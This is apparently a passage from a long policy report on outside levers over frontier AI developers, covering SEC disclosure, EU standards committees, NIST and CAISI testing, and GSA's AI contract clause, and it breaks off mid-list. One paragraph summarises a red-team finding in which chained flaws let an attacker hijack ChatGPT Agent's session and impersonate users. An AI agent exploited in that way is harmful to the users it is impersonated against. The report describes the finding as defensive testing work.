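Anthropic amended its filing on November 2, 2026, a week after publishing it. The new version added third-quarter results and a warning about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

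In another amendment, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

SEC staff may have asked for either change, but nobody outside the process can check yet. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing its comment letters and the company's replies. Even if Anthropic's statement had taken effect on November 10, the letters could not have appeared before December 10.

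The available evidence suggests other causes. Rijo reads the November 2 amendment as a financial update rather than a reply to staff, though an update can also answer staff comments. Three days later METR, which had seen internal Anthropic data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimating that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. After that, Anthropic would have found it harder to keep describing the threshold as something it might soon reach.

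Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to change the wording. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as possible when it has already happened. Anthropic's lawyers could have changed "may" to "has" for that reason alone.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the filing was less open about the wider dangers of AI. He found only a brief mention of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and thought the company was downplaying this risk to look like a normal business. SEC staff aren't well placed to correct this. They can ask how an AI disaster would affect Anthropic's shareholders, but securities law doesn't require the company to measure the harm to everyone else.

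The public learned more from the disclosure about how quickly Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research, but the disclosure didn't oblige the company to slow down. Any extra safeguards come from Anthropic's own policy, which the SEC doesn't enforce. But investors could sue if the company told them it was following the policy when it wasn't.

### Leverage before and after approval

The attorneys general had the most leverage over OpenAI before they let the restructuring proceed. Delaware's review lasted 384 days. OpenAI kept training and releasing models throughout, but it couldn't safely complete the deal its investors wanted. Once the restructuring was allowed to proceed, the states had to discover a problem and go to court to change anything.

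The terms can still last for years, because OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's consent, but enforcing them is harder. Bonta's complaint names eight lawyers besides him, for a case about very complex software. The memorandum lets his office hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the major corporate changes that require 21 days' notice. If OpenAI weakened its safety testing, California might not find out, and if it did, it would have to pay for its own experts.

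The SEC can delay a share offering, which matters most to a company that is short of money. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz, so a few more months of review would hardly affect its training. It would be more vulnerable if it couldn't sell shares for years, since it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

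## Technical standards committees

The EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't define that level for software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers left such details to technical standards because few lawmakers could design a test for the software, and amending the law each time test methods improved would take years. Since 1985, the EU has set "essential requirements" in legislation and had committees of specialists write the technical detail.

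### How a European standard gets legal force

The European Commission requests harmonised standards, but private organisations write them. For AI, those organisations are CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. The first of its standards to gain legal force under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management.

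| Step | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 22, 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Until late 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body | Closed January 22, 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed June 11, 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | July 12, 2026 |
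| Assessment | Commission officials | Before citation |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | Applied from October 14, 2026 |

The last two dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Citing a standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, creates a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator must assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

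Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it follows EN 18286, a regulator who doubts its quality management has to show what is wrong. The company can use its own method instead, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence, since the company has to obey the law either way. EN 18286 deals with how a company organises and documents its work, so following it creates no presumption that the software is accurate.

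The European Commission has some control over the result. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

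The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. Once it has cited one, a member state or the European Parliament can object. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short, though it said in a February 2026 reply that it had no plans to do so.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts. More than 1,000 contribute across five working groups and the national bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Far fewer attend the main meetings. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the one in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

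CEN and CENELEC generally don't pay the experts who work on their standards. An employer usually covers the time and travel, which is easier for a large software company than for a charity. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent groups with less money. The grants average €1.65 million a year for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The total of about €4.2 million covers their work on every kind of standard, not only AI.

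The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told a meeting of committee officers that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. It added that the national bodies hold the votes. ETUC doesn't have enough experts to place one in each of the 34 member organisations, which it would need to do to influence them all directly.

Counts of who takes part differ. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

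Both counts could be roughly right if they classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on the questionnaire, while the campaigners would count the same person as a business interest. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and its membership list doesn't show employers.

Member counts also don't show who has influence. The organisation for small businesses chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects. A trade union representative leads the group that tries to widen participation. SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, sent people to Copenhagen in national delegations.

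### Missed deadlines

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 30, 2025. The target later moved to August 2025 and then to the end of 2026. EN 18286 gained legal force more than 17 months after the original deadline, and most of the other drafts were further behind. This was their state in December 2025, according to the ETUC newsletter:

| Subject | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In public enquiry |
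| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected on January 23, 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected on February 11, 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft expected that month |
| Risk management | Experts working through more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft after the Commission found the text inadequate |
| Data sets | Working draft expected by early 2026; group asking for more contributors |
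| Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 |

Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gave other reasons in his newsletter: the subject was complex, the timetable was already tight, JTC 21 was an unusually large and varied committee that had to reach consensus, and existing international standards didn't cover some of the Act's requirements. These explanations can both be true, because a committee with 1,000 listed experts can still lack people with the time and knowledge to write a standard on data sets.

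In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that they could publish a draft standard without a formal vote if it passed its public enquiry, leaving the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary. The measure would save time, but companies might have to follow a standard with faults that reviewers had already reported. EN 18286 apparently didn't skip the vote, since iTeh's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records one.

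The Commission also promised to assess all the AI standards it had requested before they went to public enquiry. Previously, experts might finish a standard and only then learn that the Commission wouldn't cite it.

### How the delay changed the law

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would have few or no harmonised standards to follow by the August deadline.

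On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that would tie the start of these duties to the availability of standards or other guidance. The law firm CMS summarizes the terms in *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, replaced the link with fixed dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
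|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |

Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The text became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, six days before the first duties would have begun. According to its preamble, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected partly because the standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies that the Act needs.

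The fixed dates removed an incentive to draft the standards slowly. Under the proposal, slow drafting could have postponed the law until the final deadline, so companies that wanted more time would have had less reason to help finish the standards. Many of the experts worked for companies that the law would regulate. The committee wouldn't have had complete control, because the Commission could also have started the countdown to the law taking effect by issuing guidance. There is no public evidence that anyone delayed the work on purpose.

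The postponement will also have some lasting effects, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design after the rules begin in December. Under the original date, the software would have had to comply from launch. Even systems already on the market must comply by August 2, 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, according to the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

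The delay began with experts and the organisations that manage them, but elected politicians decided how to respond. They could have kept the original date and let companies show compliance in their own ways, since harmonised standards are voluntary. That would have been harder for small companies, which can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to design and defend their own method.

### Why frontier models are mostly outside these standards

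The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems. A frontier model such as GPT or Claude is normally a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act, and a separate chapter sets its developer's duties. The Act presumes a model needs the strictest treatment if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Lawmakers wrote that number into the Act, so no standards committee had to choose it.

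Developers of these models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, as *It's complicated* (2025) notes. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission's AI Office, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to meet its duties under the Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Omnibus didn't postpone either date.

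The code also contains open-ended language. One commitment requires a developer to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks, and to give those people enough money, staff and computing power. In October 2026 the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment, with a checklist for developers. JTC 21 writes this kind of detail for high-risk systems.

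JTC 21 can still affect a frontier developer indirectly. A recruitment company that builds its software on a frontier model may need information from the model's developer to meet the standards on accuracy or data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will provide. The Omnibus postponed this duty along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

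As of December 2026, JTC 21 had very little leverage over frontier models. A late standard on accuracy didn't stop any developer from training or releasing a model. The committee could become more important if the Commission asks for standards on general-purpose models. Developers that followed such a standard would gain a presumption of conformity, which they don't get by following the code.

### ISO/IEC 42001

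Frontier developers already use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how managers correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management, not the safety of a particular model. The Commission concluded that the standard couldn't satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, because it defines "risk" differently and has a different purpose. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, while CEN and CENELEC separately considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may reassure customers, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

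### NIST's voluntary documents

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its best-known AI guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department that can't license or fine AI companies. NIST's career scientists and engineers develop measurements, tests and guidance that others may choose to use.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after receiving comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework advises companies to assign clear responsibilities, identify the risks of a system where it will be used, measure those risks and deal with them. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks, including false answers and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions.

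A voluntary document like this can gain legal force when a contract or statute refers to it. The generative AI profile did so in Texas:

1. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told NIST to write guidance on generative AI.
2. NIST published the profile in July 2024. No company had to follow it.
3. The profile remained available after President Trump revoked the order.
4. In June 2025 Texas adopted the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026 and mentions the profile by name.

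The Texas law bans, among other things, developing AI that is intended to encourage self-harm or crime. The state's attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct. A company has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's profile or another recognised framework. The profile is voluntary, but a company that follows neither it nor another recognised framework may lose this defence.

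Texas lawmakers also gave NIST some influence over future cases, perhaps unintentionally, because the law refers to the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile. NIST can therefore change what the defence requires by revising the profile, without a vote in Texas. Political leaders can influence those revisions. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework. That instruction didn't directly concern the generative AI profile, but it shows that career scientists don't have final control over NIST's guidance.

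The effect on frontier developers is probably small, because the Texas bans are narrow, large developers already have internal reviews, and they can rely on another recognised framework.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, has more direct contact with their developers. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and directed it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on avoiding what he considered unnecessary regulation.

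These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power of its own to block a release. Its influence depends mainly on finding problems that developers want to fix. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with another technique, an attacker could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

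In that case, the testing changed a product that people were using. But the flaw was easy to demonstrate and quick to fix, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix it. A voluntary agreement would face a much harder test if a finding required months of retraining or a cancelled launch.

Developers' agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are voluntary, but CAISI is less separate from government coercion than that suggests. The Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. When Congress asked who had analysed the models suspended in June 2026, the bureau's chief pointed to CAISI. A developer can legally refuse a test, but it has to consider how the Commerce Department might use export controls.

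### Expert work or political choices?

The Commission defends the industry's large role in European standards by pointing to its expertise. Turning a law into tests requires people who know how AI systems work, and many of those people work for companies that build them. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because the rules would exclude those companies. This concern is reasonable, since without practitioners JTC 21 might produce tests that nobody can run or that a badly designed system can easily pass.

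Some of the choices standards committees make aren't purely technical. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. Engineers can measure the gap reliably, but they can't use their technical expertise to determine whether three percentage points is acceptable. According to the ETUC newsletter, the planned bias standard covers, among other things, bias that the AI's provider and user specify as "unwanted". That wording could give companies some say over which biases count.

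The law limits these choices. *It's complicated* points out that if the Act requires tests for discrimination only in a system's input data, a standard can't necessarily require tests of the results too. The Commission's rejection of the cybersecurity draft also shows that officials check the committee's work. There is strong evidence that companies find it easier to take part, but not of how they have used that advantage. The minutes and drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether company experts have weakened any particular clause.

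The secrecy is harder to defend than the companies' presence. JTC 21's participants may not reveal who said what or whom the speaker works for. The creator of a public tracking website wrote in an account published by AI Standards Hub that getting a clear picture of the drafts used to require access to meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes. Even a finished standard may cost money. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that standards bodies rely on sales for funding, which led to court cases over access to rules with legal force.

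In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), the Ombudsman replied that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest extends to documents from the drafting process.

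On November 27 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standards process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply. CEN and CENELEC sell the finished standards, so they have some commercial reason to keep drafts confidential. That reason is much weaker for a list of the experts' employers, because publishing it would hardly reduce sales.

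## Contract terms for AI bought by government

A large customer can give NIST's voluntary guidance legal force through a contract, as Texas did through a statute. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted standard terms for the AI that US federal agencies buy through its shared contracts. The draft would have required vendors to supply, on request, documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It would also have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", even one that the developer's usage policy prohibited.

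### How an agency buys AI

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants software to summarise the medical evidence in benefit claims. Its staff describe the task and then follow three memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. If an AI system's output would be a main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone, such as refusing a benefit, the agency must first test the system, assess its likely impact and keep monitoring it. M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchasing. It restricts vendors from training their models on government data and asks agencies to favour American AI. M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". It requires contracts for large language models to include "Unbiased AI Principles" on truthfulness and political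 neutrality.

The agency could negotiate its own contract, but it is quicker to order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products whose prices and terms GSA has already agreed with vendors.

| Stage | Who acts | What officials can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Agency's programme staff and chief AI officer | Whether to use AI, and whether to waive some of the checks on high-impact uses |
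| Shared contract | GSA | Which offers and prices to accept |
| Standard clause | GSA contracting officer | Whether the clause applies, and whether to add it to an existing contract |
| Order | Agency's contracting officer | Product, quantity, extra requirements and some changes to the clause |
| Performance checks | Agency staff | Which tests to run, and whether to suspend the system |

The agency's security officials also have to approve the system.

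GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of clause 552.239-7001, let the parties to an individual order revise the paragraphs on intellectual property, privacy, data export and model changes if both agreed. They couldn't revise the paragraphs on American AI, disclosure, neutrality or the government's right to test and suspend the system, nor could they change the clause's priority over the vendor's own terms.

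The licence for any lawful purpose was in the intellectual property paragraph, so a contracting officer could have agreed to narrow it for a particular order. A vendor would still have had to accept the broad version in its shared contract and then persuade each agency to narrow it.

In practice, contracting officers have less freedom over the shared contract. GSA updates all its Schedule contracts at once through a "mass modification". According to the law firm Bradley (2026), contracting officers can grant exceptions but rarely do, and GSA can decline to extend the contract of a vendor that hasn't accepted a pending change.

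### The March and June drafts

GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6 as part of a planned contract update, Refresh 31, and gave the public 14 days to comment. Vendors would have had 60 days to accept the update once GSA issued it. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that federal law requires 60 days' public notice for procurement policies that significantly affect parties outside the agency, so the short comment period might have supported a legal challenge. After industry complained, GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and removed the clause from Refresh 31 (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*).

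A second draft followed on June 17. This time GSA published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, allowed 47 days for comments and held a public listening session.

| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which it didn't define | Contracts under which a large language model processes government data, except for models in common commercial products or incidental use |
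| Licence | Any lawful government purpose; the system must not refuse requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies" | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order, using commercially available features |
| Vendor's own terms | The clause overrides them if they conflict | The same |
| American AI | Only American systems, with no component made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity | Vendors must "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control; incidental foreign components allowed |
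| Disclosure | All AI systems used, and any changes made to meet foreign or commercial rules, within 30 days of the award | All models used, normally within 120 days of starting work; changes made to meet foreign government rules, normally within 30 days of the award; trade secrets and model weights exempt |
| Termination | Vendor pays reasonable shutdown costs if the agency ends the contract because it broke the neutrality rules | Vendor pays capped costs, and only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice |
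| Data rights | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; vendors can't train models on its data | The same, but vendors keep their existing material in its original form |

The licence was the most important change for frontier developers. Under the March draft, a developer couldn't have relied on its usage policy to stop an agency from, say, analysing people's movements in bulk, as long as the analysis was lawful. The draft expressly didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model trained to refuse to write malware could have kept refusing. It gave much less protection to filters and instructions that the developer adds around the model.

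Vendors found this distinction unclear. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, asked GSA in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* to state that vendors could keep legal, security and essential safety safeguards. It warned that agencies might otherwise be unable to buy the safe models already on the market. Baker Botts noted that developers sometimes block a type of question because their model answers it badly, so removing the block could break the same clause's rule on truthfulness.

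The June licence largely removed the conflict by limiting agencies to the product's commercial features. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* lists the government's rights under the licence to operate the model, let authorised staff and contractors use it, and connect it to government systems, but lists no ban on refusals. The clause still overrode the vendor's conflicting terms, but an agency that has bought a product with its normal safeguards has less reason to argue that they break the contract. A dispute could still arise if an order described a use that the developer's policy prohibits.

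OMB's M-25-22 set a policy of maximising the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. GSA's March draft went further and banned all other AI. Few products could have met that requirement, since a US company's model may depend on training data labelled in Kenya and chips made in Taiwan. The Coalition also argued that foreign governments could cite the ban to justify shutting out American AI. In June GSA returned to OMB's wording, which was to "maximize" the use of American AI.

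### Who asked for the changes

The June draft included some of the changes the industry had requested. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the trade-secret exemption as an apparent response to companies' concerns about disclosure. The Coalition had asked GSA to judge a model's nationality by who controls it rather than by the origin of every part, and the June test did roughly that.

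The second round of comments covered finer points. Software companies that build on someone else's model complained that they couldn't make the developer comply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the same association under a new name, gave the example that a contractor would have to state whether a model had been adapted to foreign rules, which model developers don't normally tell their customers.

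GSA issued the clause at the end of September with further changes, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This is how it dealt with some of the requests:

| Request | Who made it | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out AI that contractors use only internally | Coalition | Accepted, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
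| Keep vendors' own material out of the outputs that government owns | Coalition | Accepted |
| Apply subcontractors' duties only if they handle government data | Nvidia | Accepted |
| Ease the duties passed down to developers of open-weight models, which publish their weights | PSC, a contractors' association | Foreign-control exemption for fully open models, but not for those that publish only their weights |
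| Leave out business software with built-in AI features | Coalition | Rejected; the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools |
| Let the clause override vendors' terms only on data security | Coalition | Rejected; it still overrides any conflicting terms |

Even when a change matches a request, the request may not have caused it, especially when several companies made similar points. But a GSA spokesperson said the revisions reflected the feedback, and PSC (2026) had already welcomed the narrower licence in June's draft.

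GSA also narrowed the neutrality rules at each stage. The March draft banned responses that favoured "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA dropped the example in June but kept the ban. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, and that the neutrality principles were among the disputed subjects. The issued clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty.

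The suspension term became tougher. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems, but the issued clause lets the government suspend it "at any time".

### Is the clause final?

The clause has been in force since October 19, 2026, but GSA hasn't made it a permanent regulation. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", an authorised departure from its existing purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. GSA has promised another public comment period before it makes that rule but hasn't set a date.

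Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to include it in Refresh 34, the update to all Schedule contracts set for November 6. If GSA kept to that date and allowed 60 days, as it had planned for Refresh 31, vendors have until January 5, 2027 to accept.

GSA rewrote the substance of the clause between March and September without formal rulemaking. The 14-day comment period would have left little time for detailed objections, so extending it probably mattered a great deal. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported in October that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

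### How agencies check performance

The March draft let the government run its own automated tests on the working system at any time, covering bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It didn't have to show the vendor its test questions or methods. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But a vendor can't easily challenge a failing score if it doesn't know what the test measured. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to explain the basis for a finding of non-compliance. The issued clause keeps the government's right to run the tests.

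Vendors also have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, makes its answers less truthful or increases its bias. Developers often update a model without changing its name, so the veterans' department could test a summariser in June and find in July that it had started leaving out important evidence, although the department hadn't changed anything. The March draft also required vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days before replacing it.

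A company that knowingly bills the government for something that breaks the contract could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Baker Botts warned that M-26-04 could help someone sue under this law because it calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". The Supreme Court has held that officials can't make a term material just by calling it material. A court would also consider whether the government had kept paying after it learned of the problem.

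The company at risk is often a reseller or software firm rather than the model's developer. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses the model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate. The software company would be responsible for a system that another company controls.

### What the government pays

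In August and September 2025, GSA announced government-wide "OneGov" deals at almost no cost. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents per agency for Grok. GSA also reached a $1 deal with Anthropic. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) describes that price as $1 per user. If two million federal employees had signed up at that price, Anthropic would have earned $2 million.

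The Pentagon offered more, signing agreements in June and July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These were separate from GSA's shared contracts. The table below compares the full amount, if spent in one year, with each company's approximate revenue. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annualised revenue at the end of 2025 (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12), and the figure for Google is its parent company Alphabet's revenue for 2025.

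| Developer | Pentagon ceiling | Total revenue | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $20 billion | 200 / 20,000 = 1% |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $9 billion | 200 / 9,000 = 2.2% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $200 million | $400 billion | 200 / 400,000 = 0.05% |

Actual spending may have been much lower. When the Pentagon signed the OpenAI agreement, it committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling and 0.01% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. But the table leaves out models that agencies buy through companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. If those sales were as large as the full Pentagon ceiling, the federal government would still account for only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue and 4% of Anthropic's. Both companies grew quickly in 2026, so the same sums would now be a smaller share.

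The low prices didn't last. Anthropic's $1 deal was due to end on October 31, 2026, after a one-month extension. Four days before that, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies would instead pay for the amount of text the models process, at 40% off with no minimum purchase. An agency whose use would normally cost $1 million would pay $600,000. By then its staff might have spent a year building their work around Claude, making it harder to switch. The rules on exporting data in standard formats should make switching easier, but the agency would still have to retrain staff and rebuild software.

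### Do government terms reach other customers?

Government terms could affect all customers if developers find it cheaper to maintain one product than two. A developer that builds tools for exporting data, logging staff access and running a customer's own tests can also sell them to banks and hospitals. Private buyers can also copy GSA's clause. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that companies borrow the clause's combination of advance notice, early access to the next model and tests run by the buyer. But this is one blogger's advice, and Zava warns companies not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

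Developers can also keep a separate government version, and some did so before GSA drafted the clause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic could make that change without making Claude refuse less often for the public. Separate versions also weaken Baker Botts' argument that a company might struggle to obey both the March draft and the EU's AI Act. A developer could have removed a filter for US agencies and kept it for customers in Europe, though maintaining two versions costs money.

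Developers can decline to sell, too. The Coalition warned that burdensome terms would drive companies out of the federal market, and Baker Botts thought the March terms might make federal sales uneconomic for AI companies that earn little from them. Trade groups have an interest in saying so, but the revenue figures support them. OpenAI would lose about 1% of its revenue if it gave up a Pentagon contract that paid its full ceiling, and almost nothing if it gave up a $1 contract. A small software firm that sells mainly to federal agencies, however, may have to accept whatever terms GSA sets.

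Developers have reasons beyond current revenue to keep selling to the government. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so a company might accept awkward terms to compete for larger contracts later. A federal contract can also reassure other cautious customers. Anthropic agreed to its new discount around the time the clause took effect, which suggests that the final terms weren't bad enough to drive it away. Its agreement is weak evidence about the March terms, which the Pentagon was also pressing Anthropic to accept for military use.

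In October 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice agreed to provide ChatGPT Enterprise to about 2,500 staff, and OpenAI announced at the same time that its business customers could store their data in the UK. The ministry's order may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI had already introduced local storage in the EU and several Asian countries that year, so it probably had enough commercial demand to offer it in the UK anyway.

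Terms on data storage, testing and notice are the most likely to spread, because other customers want them too. Terms on refusals are easier to confine to a government version. GSA's issued clause calls for reasonable efforts in how vendors "design, train, and configure" a model, which could in principle affect the version everyone uses, but developers already want their models to be accurate. So far, vendors have gotten GSA to change its terms, but there is no public evidence that any developer has retrained a model or changed its commercial usage policy because of the clause.

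## Approving and excluding government suppliers

A developer that accepts every term in GSA's clause may still be unable to sell to an agency. Security officials must approve the system that runs its model, and the head of a department can exclude a supplier as a security risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic on this ground in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for every lawful purpose.

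### Security approval

Agencies usually reach a frontier model through a cloud service. GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies share one security assessment of a service instead of each starting from nothing. The traditional route works like this:

1. The cloud company finds an agency willing to sponsor it.
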